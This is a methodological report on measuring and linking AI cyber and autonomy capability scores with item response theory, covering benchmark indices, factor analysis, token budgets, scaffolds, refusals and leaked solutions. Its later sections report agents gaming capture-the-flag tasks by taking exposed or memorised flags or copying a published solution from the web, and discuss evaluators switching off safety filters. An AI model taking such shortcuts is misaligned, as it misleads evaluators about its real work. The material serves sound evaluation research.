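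Evaluators can check for hidden bias by linking the same suites through a second route, for instance with a different kind of hint and different agents. Suppose one route puts a task at 3.2 and the other at 4.4, each with a standard error of 0.4. The gap of 1.2 is about twice its standard error of 0.57, which suggests that at least one route has a bias not reflected in its standard error. Averaging the two estimates would hide the problem, so evaluators should first look for the faulty link.

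## Whether cyber and autonomy results form one capability or several

Linking the scores from two suites can make them comparable only if the suites measure much the same ability. Agents that do well on a cyber suite may also do well on a self-replication suite because both draw on one general capability, or because separate skills happen to have improved together. If the skills are separate, a dangerous strength in one of them might not show in a single combined score.

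### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a well-known attempt to reduce many benchmarks to one number. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which fits a formula like the two-parameter IRT model to average scores on whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

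C is a language model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark's slope is shallow if its tasks range from very easy to very hard, and steep if they are all about equally hard. The researchers estimated these quantities from 1,324 scores, covering 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The paper fixes the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead fixes the scores of two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, these two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model is relative to them.

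The index can compare language models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link the tests. In the data Epoch AI shows for three mathematics benchmarks, LLaMA-65B has a score only on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, where it got 54%. GPT-5 has scores only on a mock competition exam (91%) and the much harder FrontierMath (27%). GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock exam, which helps show how much harder the exam is. With many such overlaps, the fit can place LLaMA-65B at about 112 and GPT-5 at 150 on the index.

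Ho and colleagues checked the index against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The index also reproduces benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This check is weaker because those scores were used to fit the index.

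The paper reports two limits of its method. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few AI models have done well on them yet. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so some of the apparent capability may come from the scaffold.

The general index provides little direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 component benchmarks, but many of the cyber benchmarks in Epoch AI's separate Cyber ECI are not among them. The closest component to autonomy named in the paper is SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said that METR's benchmarks were not inputs at launch, though it might add them later. That makes the index's match with METR's time horizons more informative.

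### What whole-benchmark averages leave out

Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual tasks. Averages let them include far more benchmarks but discard most of the information needed to calibrate hints.

An analyst could roughly estimate the effect of hints by entering CyberGym's level 0 and level 1 as separate benchmarks and measuring the gap between their difficulties, but the averages do not show which tasks an agent solved at each level. ProtoArena's totals were compatible with a wide range of hint effects for the same reason. Averages also make it hard to distinguish a hint that helps a little on every task from one that makes a few tasks much easier and leaves the rest as hard as before.

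The slope has a similar problem. A benchmark's slope depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, as well as on the discrimination of each task. If a hint helps more on easy tasks than on hard ones, the range of difficulty widens and the slope falls. The slope also falls if success on each hinted task depends less on ability, as happened in the physics tutoring study. Lee and colleagues could detect that change because they had students' answers to each question.

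Entering hint levels separately would also distort the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight, even though the underlying results are the same. With four hint levels of CyberGym, the index would count the same tasks four times and give more weight to whatever they measure.

### Why scores rise together

One reason to treat cyber and autonomy results as one capability is that AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Within cyber, the six agents in AgentCyberRange rank in almost the same order on the web and network tracks. The rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.99 without hints and 0.94 with all the hints. With only six agents, however, an observed correlation of 0.94 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true correlation of little more than 0.5.

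Correlations like these can arise even if the skills are unrelated. Suppose cyber skill and research skill both improve with every generation of AI models, and this trend alone gives each skill a standard deviation of 2 logits across all agents. Each agent also has its own strengths and weaknesses, which are independent between the two skills and have a standard deviation of 1 logit. The correlation across all agents is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, but among agents from the same generation it is zero. Differences in model size can produce the same effect.

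A correlation produced by scale or release date can still be useful. If developers keep improving everything at once, a general index will predict the next model's cyber results quite well. The prediction is least reliable in two cases that evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about: when a developer trains hard on one skill, and when comparing the few newest agents, which have similar general scores.

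Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the general index predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The paper cites a separate analysis of nearly the same data in which two components explain most of the variation. The first is close to the general index, and the second, nicknamed "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

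In CyberGym's original 2025 tests, language models specialised for software engineering did poorly at reproducing vulnerabilities, although that task also involves reading and running code. Those models are long out of date, and the best general-purpose agents are now strong at both kinds of task. But the result is a reason not to assume that training on one kind of coding task improves all the others.

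The evidence on whether cyber skill and autonomy are one capability is mostly indirect. AISI's cyber time horizon and METR's software time horizon have recently doubled at similar rates, but two abilities can grow equally fast even if the best agent at one is not the best at the other. To test for a shared ability, an analyst would compare agents' results on both suites, controlling for release date and, where known, model size.

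### What factor analysis finds

Factor analysis is the standard way to estimate how many abilities a set of test results reflects. It tries to explain the correlations between tests with a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. With one factor and standardised scores, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if two cyber suites have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their correlation should be 0.72. If the observed correlation is 0.9, the suites probably share something the factor doesn't capture.

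*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to more than 4,000 language models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. It compared six possible structures on repeated samples of questions. In the table, misfit is RMSEA, a standard measure for which lower is better. The last column is the chance that the fitted structure ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

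| Structure | Misfit | Correct ranking on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 95% |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 90% |
| Abilities for each benchmark that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 94% |
| Correlated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 73% |
| A general ability plus an unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.05 | 95% |
| The same, but with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 77% |

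Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which has a general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark. It fits the correlations well and is among the best at predicting held-out answers. The most flexible structure has the lowest misfit but predicts those answers much worse, a sign of overfitting. Prediction alone would not have been enough to choose the bifactor model, since six unrelated abilities do as well in the last column.

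General ability in this study is closely tied to model size. A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor. The associated change is 0.52 for the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the abilities specific to the other five benchmarks. This fits the idea that scale produces much of the correlation between benchmarks.

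Two further results weaken the case for adding up scores. Some flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is poor evidence that the benchmark labels correspond to real abilities. When the researchers ranked the language models by the general factor, after adjusting for other influences, only one from the leaderboard's original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. A summary score may therefore give a fairly reliable broad ranking but not reliably identify the strongest systems.

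None of the six benchmarks tests hacking or long autonomous work. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two senior authors from AISI, is closer to AI safety, but it measures how AI models behave, not what they can do. The researchers collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

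One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. The three-factor version was chosen, and its factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). Three benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests fell at one end of the strictness factor, and one that rewards answering harmless requests fell at the other. Opposing scores would therefore partly cancel out in an average of all eight.

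Differences in grading may explain some of this pattern. All four benchmarks on the strictness factor use language models as judges, and none of the other four do. The two on the contextual harm factor are the only ones that grade by matching strings. A shorter account of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes its factor names as summaries of the pattern of loadings that could use more validation. Cyber suites could similarly produce a misleading factor if some of them shared a scaffold or a grading program.

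In ExploitBench, persistence and technical failures explain an apparent difference in exploitation skill at least as well as skill itself does. GPT-5.5 triggered more flaws than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained control inside the sandbox on fewer, which could suggest that triggering flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. When automatic messages urged the agents to continue, however, GPT-5.5 gained control on far more flaws than Gemini.

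### Skills that compensate and skills that are each required

Multidimensional IRT gives each agent several abilities instead of one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that evaluators should state what they mean by capability, give the most common version. With two abilities it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Each task has its own a₁ and a₂, which measure how much it depends on each ability. Many combinations of θ₁ and θ₂ give a 50% chance of success, so b is an overall threshold rather than the ability level at which an agent succeeds half the time. The model is compensatory, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

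Many attacks don't work like that. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) notes that an attacker has to find a weakness and then design an exploit for it, so an agent that is brilliant at one and hopeless at the other will fail. A model in which each skill is required multiplies the chances:

P(success) = P(finds the weakness) × P(exploits it)

In the illustrative table below, a₁ and a₂ are 1 and all difficulties and thresholds are 0. The last column shows the chance of success under the second model if a hint reveals the weakness.

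| Ability to find | Ability to exploit | Chance if skills compensate | Chance if both are required | Same, with the weakness revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | −3 | 50% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| −3 | 3 | 50% | 4.5% | 95% |

The compensatory model treats all three agents as equal. In the other model, the last two have the same unaided success rate, but the hint barely helps one and helps the other by about 6 logits. No single ability score could predict both hinted results. Hinted runs can therefore help measure separate skills as well as difficulty, because the unaided run requires both skills while the hinted run mainly tests exploitation.

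Jo and Wilson also describe two simpler models in which an agent either has a skill or lacks it. In the first, a task requires every skill on a list, and in the second, any one of them is enough. Both allow for slips by agents that have the required skills and lucky guesses by those that don't. The second model suits a network with several independent routes in, where a defender has to worry about an agent's best skill. If every route contains the same difficult step, the agent's worst skill matters more.

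### Measurement layouts

An analyst can assume that strength in one capability partly makes up for weakness in another. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses measurement layouts, which are IRT models that take ratings of each task's demands as an input. Two language models rated how much about 19,500 benchmark questions required each of 18 cognitive capabilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the remaining 16 into eight.

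For each capability that a question needs, the margin m is the AI system's level minus the demand. The margins combine into the log-odds of success:

log-odds = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of exp(−τm))

Here α is a constant that is the same for all systems. When τ is close to zero, the formula takes the plain average of the margins, so strengths offset weaknesses. When τ is large, the smallest margin determines the result.

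Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after simulating 20 artificial agents with known capabilities. At that setting, the correlation between true and estimated levels was between 0.76 and 0.92 for each of the eight capabilities. They used the same formula to create the results and to analyse them, so the simulation shows that the method can recover a capability profile if the formula is right. They acknowledge that it does not test whether real tasks follow the formula.

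They then profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. All six were strong in language and factual knowledge and weak in reasoning about objects and actions. One of the largest differences between systems was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next system 2.37. Comparing systems on the same capability is safer than comparing capabilities within one system, because a demand of 4 on one capability may not be as hard as a demand of 4 on another.

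For cyber tasks, the ratings could cover skills such as finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network, and a hint would lower one or more of those ratings. The current formula would need to change first, because it can treat a helpful hint as making a task harder. Suppose a task needs two skills, an agent has margins of 3 and 0, α is 0 and τ is 1. The predicted chance of success is 66%. If a hint removes the need for the first skill, that margin drops out of the average and the prediction falls to 50%. Multiplying the chances of passing each step avoids this problem.

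### The objection that capability has no natural unit

Even if one number describes agents well, equal differences in that number may not reflect equal differences in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that benchmark results can show which AI model is better but not by how much. The distances on the ECI come from the assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the scores equally well.

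The distance between two scores depends on the curve used to measure it. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% is the same distance as going from 73% to 88%. On the complementary log-log curve, an asymmetric alternative that statisticians also use, the second step is only about three quarters as long as the first. This matters more for particular gaps, but Lewis considers it a fairly minor problem for the overall trend, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the AI models.

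Researchers do use such gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that the median academic paper tests AI models 10.45 ECI points behind the best available, and describes this as about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The figure of 1.3 depends on the index having a meaningful unit, though the finding that papers test outdated models does not.

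Lewis's larger worry is that new benchmarks can skew the capability scale. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where newer AI models are also strongest. They separate AI models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. This could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. A cyber index could be skewed in the same way if most of its scores came from hinted tests. For example, an index built mainly on CyberGym's level 1 would measure the ability to exploit known flaws more than the ability to find new ones.

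The objection is weaker against hint effects on particular tasks. A hint effect in logits describes a change in the odds of success on those tasks, which evaluators can check by running them. It can be useful without representing a fixed amount of "capability". Problems start when someone adds it to an ability score from another suite or treats it as a distance on a general index.

### Three ways to report the results

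Evaluators could publish one index, a score for each domain, or a general score together with domain scores.

| Report | Claims it can support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One index | How fast AI is improving overall, and which new systems to test first | Missing an agent with one unusually dangerous skill |
| A score for each domain | Which agents are stronger at cyber tasks, and how fast that domain is moving | Treating scores from different domains as equal amounts of one ability |
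| General and domain scores | Whether an agent is more dangerous in one domain than its general level suggests | Mistaking noise, or the effect of a scaffold, for a special skill |

A single index is most useful for watching trends. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version to track progress in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says this version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared with those of the public index because too few results link the two. Trend warnings also need confirmation, because when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. A low general score is therefore poor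 evidence that an agent is safe.

Domain scores solve part of this problem, but a domain can also be too broad. Epoch AI built its Cyber ECI from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well AI models construct exploits. These benchmarks support Epoch AI's conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, but they are much weaker evidence about finding vulnerabilities. Booz Allen, a consultancy, reports two cyber scores, one for finding vulnerabilities in real software and one for how far a model gets through an intrusion on its own. Defenders learn more from these two scores than they would from one combined score.

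Reporting both a general score and domain scores seems the most useful of the three when the data allow it. Suppose a cyber task's log-odds of success are g + c − b, where g is general ability, c is extra cyber ability and b is the task's difficulty, here 1. For an agent with g = 0 and c = 2, the predicted chance of success is 27% using the general score alone and 73% using both. Estimating c would require several cyber suites with different scaffolds and graders, because with only one suite an analyst couldn't distinguish a real cyber specialist from an agent that happens to suit that suite.

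Epoch AI's published scores do something similar, though they don't isolate the extra ability. If a model with a general ECI of 155 has a mathematics score of 160, it performs on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in these domain scores too, so the scores can't show relative strengths or weaknesses for those two models. If GPT-5 is unusually weak in some domain, other models may look stronger there than they are.

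*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking key milestones directly instead of combining them into one number. This suits the thresholds in developers' safety policies, which describe actions such as carrying out a whole attack without human help. An index or domain score can't show that an agent has passed such a threshold, because a high-scoring agent may still lack one skill the action requires. For self-replication, evaluators could report results for hacking, obtaining computing resources and copying separately to show where an agent fails, and have it attempt the whole chain unaided to see whether it can replicate.

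## Budgets, scaffolds, refusals and shortcuts that change measured difficulty

Whether evaluators report one score or several, they assume that agents of equal ability are equally likely to solve each task. A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group of agents than for another group of equal ability. For example, a task that takes ten million tokens to solve shows DIF between agents with a budget of two million tokens and agents with a budget of fifty million. A task also shows DIF if some agents saw its solution during training and others did not.

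### How to test for differential item functioning

Zhu tested anchor benchmarks for DIF by adding a term for later models. The same kind of term can compare any two groups of agents on one task:

log-odds of success = θ − b + d × g

Here g is 1 for agents in one group and 0 for agents in the other, and d is how many logits easier the task is for the first group. The term has the same form as a hint effect. Evaluators choose and record which runs get a hint, but they often don't record what causes DIF.

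To estimate d, an analyst can run a logistic regression for each task, using ability estimates from other tasks. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a simpler alternative. It sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the two groups' odds of success within each band, and combines the results. Suppose each band contains ten agents from developer A and ten from developer B. In the weaker band, 2 of A's agents and 5 of B's solve the task, and in the stronger band, 5 of A's and 8 of B's do. The odds of success are four times as high for B's agents in both bands, so the task is about 1.4 logits easier for them than for equally able agents from A.

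In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used both methods to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. They simulated 5,000 sets of results with no DIF to learn how large a difference chance could produce. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 of 398 requests when models were matched on one overall score, but only one when they were matched separately on direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from treating several tendencies as one, although the researchers warn that the narrower matching could also hide real differences between developers.

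With groups this small, a short list of flags is weak evidence that DIF is rare. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applies the same procedure to a large knowledge test, comparing other model families with 319 Llama models, and flags 30% to 45% of the questions. Shifts in difficulty can also be as large as a hint effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) finds that translating school mathematics questions out of English changed their difficulty by an average of 1.14 logits, up or down.

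Neither method can detect a condition that affects every task equally. If a safety filter made every task one logit harder for one developer's agents, their estimated abilities would fall by one logit, and no task would stand out.

Some cyber suites have results for only five or six agents, which is too few to compare groups. Evaluators can instead rerun the same agent on the same tasks with one condition changed. This holds ability constant and also reveals shifts in difficulty that affect every task.

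### Budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, using 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens (calculated from AISI's fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0). A token cap therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's 20-hour cyber range, "The Last Ones", with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

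Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. At the steepness calculated earlier from METR's data, these increases correspond to about 1.5 and 1.7 logits. This conversion is rough because cyber tasks may have a different steepness, but it suggests that a twentyfold increase in budget can help about as much as the full guidance in ProtoArena. Among models released over the past year, horizons also rose about 60% faster at the larger budget.

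*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions behind AISI's cyber results. The software summarised earlier parts of a run when the agent's memory filled up, and the agent received feedback on whether it had completed the task. Without these aids, some of the extra tokens might have been useless. The researchers recommend reporting success as a curve over a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets.

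An agent that runs out of tokens may have failed for another reason. Institutes and agencies from nine governments or blocs examined this in the joint exercise that produced the hierarchical model of temperature described earlier. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Model E, one of the two anonymous models, reached the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit hardly raised its success rate. Both models got most of the benefit of extra tokens before one million. AISI's more recent agents kept improving far beyond that point, and in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* they solved about 8% of tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

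The effect of budget depends on the agent as well as the task. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of its roughly 15 tasks within the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, so a short limit would understate Mythos Preview's lead.

### Hints as saved budget

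A hint can act partly as extra budget, because an agent given the address of a vulnerable page doesn't have to spend steps looking for it. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues allowed 150 steps per web application at every hint level. With 1,500 steps, their agents might have found more of the pages unaided, and the hint would then have seemed to help less.

Evaluators can separate the two effects by running every task with and without the hint at two or more budgets. A simple model for the results is

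log-odds of success = θ − b + δH + κ ln(B/B₀) + ω H ln(B/B₀)

where H is 1 with the hint and 0 without, B is the budget and B₀ is a reference budget. The budget effect κ is the gain from multiplying an unhinted agent's budget by e, or about 2.7. The hint is worth δ at the reference budget, and ω says how its value changes as the budget grows. If the hint mainly saves tokens, ω is negative. The following success rates are invented:

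| Budget | Without the hint | With the hint | Hint effect in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 10% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | 45% | 0.6 |

In this case, about two thirds of the hint's apparent value at the small budget came from saving tokens. The remaining 0.6 logits could come from information the agent would not have found by itself, or from sparing it a search that needs more than 50 million tokens. None of the hint comparisons described earlier varies hint level and budget independently in this way. Cybench's guided mode changed the hints and the budget together.

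The formula gives every task the same budget effect, which is too simple if extra tokens help only on long tasks. An analyst could let κ vary with human time, or model the number of tokens needed for success directly. In the second approach, a run still active at the cap shows only that success would have taken more tokens than the cap. A run the agent abandoned early is different, because a larger budget would not have changed it.

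Evaluators can estimate success at smaller budgets without separate runs. Seah and colleagues simulated smaller limits from completed runs by counting a success only if the agent had used no more tokens than the simulated limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes this kind of paired comparison as the most credible evidence about budgets, and finds that Cybench scores rise with spending. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under the smaller limit, which may be false if the agent knows its budget and plans around it. It also can't estimate success above the largest limit used. Rerunning only the failed tasks at a higher limit, as Lyptus appears to have done, mixes the effect of the larger budget with that of a second attempt.

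### Scaffold

Even at equal budgets, scaffolds can give different results. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares its own system for finding security flaws in AI agents with OpenAI's Codex. Codex succeeded on 38.4% of tasks with its default token cap and 46.3% with AgentXploit's cap, while AgentXploit succeeded on 59.3%. On the log-odds scale, the gap between Codex at its default cap and AgentXploit is 0.85 logits. The larger budget accounts for about 0.3 of this, and other differences between the systems account for about 0.5.

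Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the scaffold's contribution by splitting an agent's ability into two parts:

log-odds of success = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − b

Treating an agent's language model and scaffold separately makes it easier to link benchmarks. Two leaderboards may have hardly any agents in common but still share many language models and scaffolds, each of which can serve as an anchor. The researchers used this split to combine results from four coding benchmarks.

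To test it, they hid the results of some agents whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. The table shows how many random pairs of one success and one failure each method ranked correctly:

| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Model part plus scaffold part | 93.0% | 92.3% |
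| Ordinary IRT fitted to all results, including the hidden ones | 94.9% | 93.5% |

The split recovers most of the available improvement. But knowing which tasks are easy improves the score on this measure, so the error in ability is more useful for linking. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability of a new combination differed from the full-benchmark estimate by 0.79 logits on average. That is about half the guidance effect in ProtoArena, so the prediction is a good starting point but can't replace running the agent.

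The split assumes that a scaffold adds the same number of logits to every model. Ge and colleagues caution that this may stop being true as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. The automatic messages in ExploitBench probably violate this assumption. At gaining control inside the sandbox, GPT-5.5 did about 0.9 logits better with the messages and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about 1.0 worse, so no single scaffold term could describe both results.

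The data must also contain models that ran in more than one scaffold. In AgentCyberRange, an analyst can compare the three models that ran in Claude Code, but no model ran in two scaffolds. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 could therefore come from the model, the scaffold or both. Running one of the models in a second scaffold would give a first estimate of the scaffold's effect.

Some settings matter less. In the multi-government exercise, neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect in the hierarchical model. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. Small effects are still possible, since Model E's raw success rate on InterCode, a set of relatively easy capture-the-flag tasks, fell from 67.5% to about 62% with two more structured prompts.

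When Seah and colleagues removed the Python tool, the agents found other ways to run Python code, but on InterCode they used many times more tokens. Under a tight token cap, removing the tool could have lowered the success rate as well. An analyst who tests scaffold and budget separately would miss this interaction.

### Refusals

When an agent refuses a task, its failure to solve it doesn't show that the task was too hard. The same is true when safety filters outside the model block an attempt. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym tests with filters off, and GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks. When they turned on OpenAI's default filters and used the default prompt, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tool. Counting those blocks as ordinary failures would lead an analyst to conclude that the agent could not solve any of the tasks.

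Turning off the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, but these refusals explain very little of their scores. If GPT-5.4 had succeeded on the refused tasks as often as on the others, it would have solved about 56 tasks instead of 54. GLM-5.1 solved only 4 tasks, and it would still have been far behind the best agents if it had solved all 23 that it refused.

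Giving up early seems to have mattered more. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Both had two hours per task, but Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes and Opus 4.6 spent 67. In the run logs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. This might reflect poor judgement, low persistence or an unstated reluctance to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 also ran below its highest reasoning setting. Evaluators could partly separate these explanations by rerunning all the tasks and telling the agent that a solution exists, although that message is itself a small hint.

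Liu and colleagues left 12 refused runs out of Claude Opus 4.7's network results, which could have a larger effect. They planned 24 runs per hint level, with three attempts at each of eight networks. If all 12 refusals occurred at the level without hints, they made up half of that level's runs, and counting them as failures would cut the model's success rate there from 15% to about 7.5%. If they were spread evenly over three levels, they would make up a sixth of the runs at each.

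In an invented example, an agent faces 50 ordinary-looking tasks, which it can solve 40% of the time, and 50 alarming-looking ones, which it can solve 10% of the time. It refuses 5 of the first kind and 35 of the second. If it attempted every task, its average success rate would be 25%.

| Treatment of refusals | Estimated success rate | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 20% | How often the agent as tested completes a task |
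| Missing results | About 33% | How often it succeeds on tasks it agrees to attempt |
| A separate model of refusal that includes the kind of task | 25% | How often it would succeed if it attempted everything |

Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for measuring what ordinary users can get the released system to do, but it is a poor way to estimate capability because an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Leaving refusals out gives an unbiased estimate only if the agent would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the ones it attempted. In the example, the agent refuses mostly hard tasks, so the estimate is too high.

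The third method uses one equation for whether the agent attempts a task and another for whether it succeeds, like the models that treat asking for a hint separately from answering. It needs some attempts at every kind of task, and it works only if the recorded features of a task explain why refused tasks are harder or easier than attempted ones. A single "tendency to refuse" for each agent may also be too simple, because Stewart and colleagues found that three related tendencies predicted hidden HarmBench responses much better than one. A model's refusals of direct requests in chat may therefore be a poor guide to what it refuses during a long cyber task.

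A simpler solution is for developers to prevent most refusals by giving trusted evaluators access to the model with its filters off, or to a version trained not to refuse. That version is a slightly different agent, so evaluators should also compare it with the original on harmless tasks.

### Shortcuts and leaked solutions

A recovered flag doesn't always show that the agent carried out an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. For each run, the paper's software orders the agent's actions and finds where the agent first really exploited the target and where the flag first appeared. A success counts as verified if the exploitation came first. Two language models judged the runs separately. When security researchers rechecked about 10% of the runs, they agreed with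 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had been shown.

Of all 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% passed this test because they followed an observed attack. Pass rates by benchmark ranged from 62% (Cybench) to 87%. For another 10.9% of flags, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag in its reasoning. Many of these are probably legitimate solutions, so the test is somewhat too strict. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The challenge directly exposed the flag in most of these cases (151), and only 17 involved memory or looking up a solution.

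Requiring an observed attack lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60, though six models are too few to measure this well. The reduction varied much more by benchmark than by model, from 11.4% on one suite to 29.8% on InterCode. An analyst who linked those two suites by flags alone would therefore treat tasks with easier shortcuts as if they required less hacking skill.

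Averages by suite can't fix this, because agents often reached the same flag in different ways. Of the challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had some successes with an observed attack and some without. A single difficulty parameter for such a challenge combines the hard task of exploiting the target with the easy task of taking the shortcut.

A memorised solution acts as an unrecorded hint. In one InterCode run, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine, said the challenge was well known, and gave the correct flag anyway. If memorising the solution raises an agent's chance of success on a task from 10% to 90%, the gain is 4.4 logits, far more than most recorded hints provide. Searching the web during a run can have the same effect. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target and took the flag from the organisers' published solution.

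Leaks also distort the measured effect of real hints. Suppose an agent has memorised the solutions to 20% of tasks and always solves them. On the rest, a hint raises its success rate from 10% to 35%, an effect of 1.6 logits. The overall rate rises from 28% to 48%, an apparent effect of only 0.9 logits. Task-by-task results avoid much of this error, since a task that the agent solves both with and without the hint drops out of the estimate. They don't correct the unaided success rate, which is still 28% instead of 10%.

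Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured leaks as a form of DIF. They compared each model's answers to original questions with its answers to reworded ones. After a correction for any change in difficulty, a model that memorised the original wording should do worse on the reworded version. They used this method because comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release had the same problem as Zhu's planned test, with no older models available for 9 of 11 benchmarks in one data set.

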